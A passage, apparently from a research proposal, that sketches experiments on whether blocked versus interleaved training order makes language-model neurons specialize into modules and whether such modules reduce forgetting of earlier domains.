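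The experiment should also vary the length of the blocks, because with only one batch per block, cyclic training would be almost the same as interleaved training. In Sandbrink and colleagues' networks, longer blocks led to more specialization, but only with gates that learned faster than the weights. An ordinary language model has no such built-in gates, so a negative result would not rule out the effect in models that have them.

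A second version of the experiment could start from a pretrained model and use the three orders only for fine-tuning. Researchers would measure the same neurons before and after fine-tuning to distinguish new specialization from what pretraining had already produced.

To test whether any resulting modules protect old skills, researchers would then train all the models on a further domain until they performed equally well on it. If the more modular models forgot less, that would be evidence that modularity protects old skills, though the order of training might have changed other things too. A stronger test would keep the training order fixed and move the boundaries between modules, for example by penalizing activity that two domains share.
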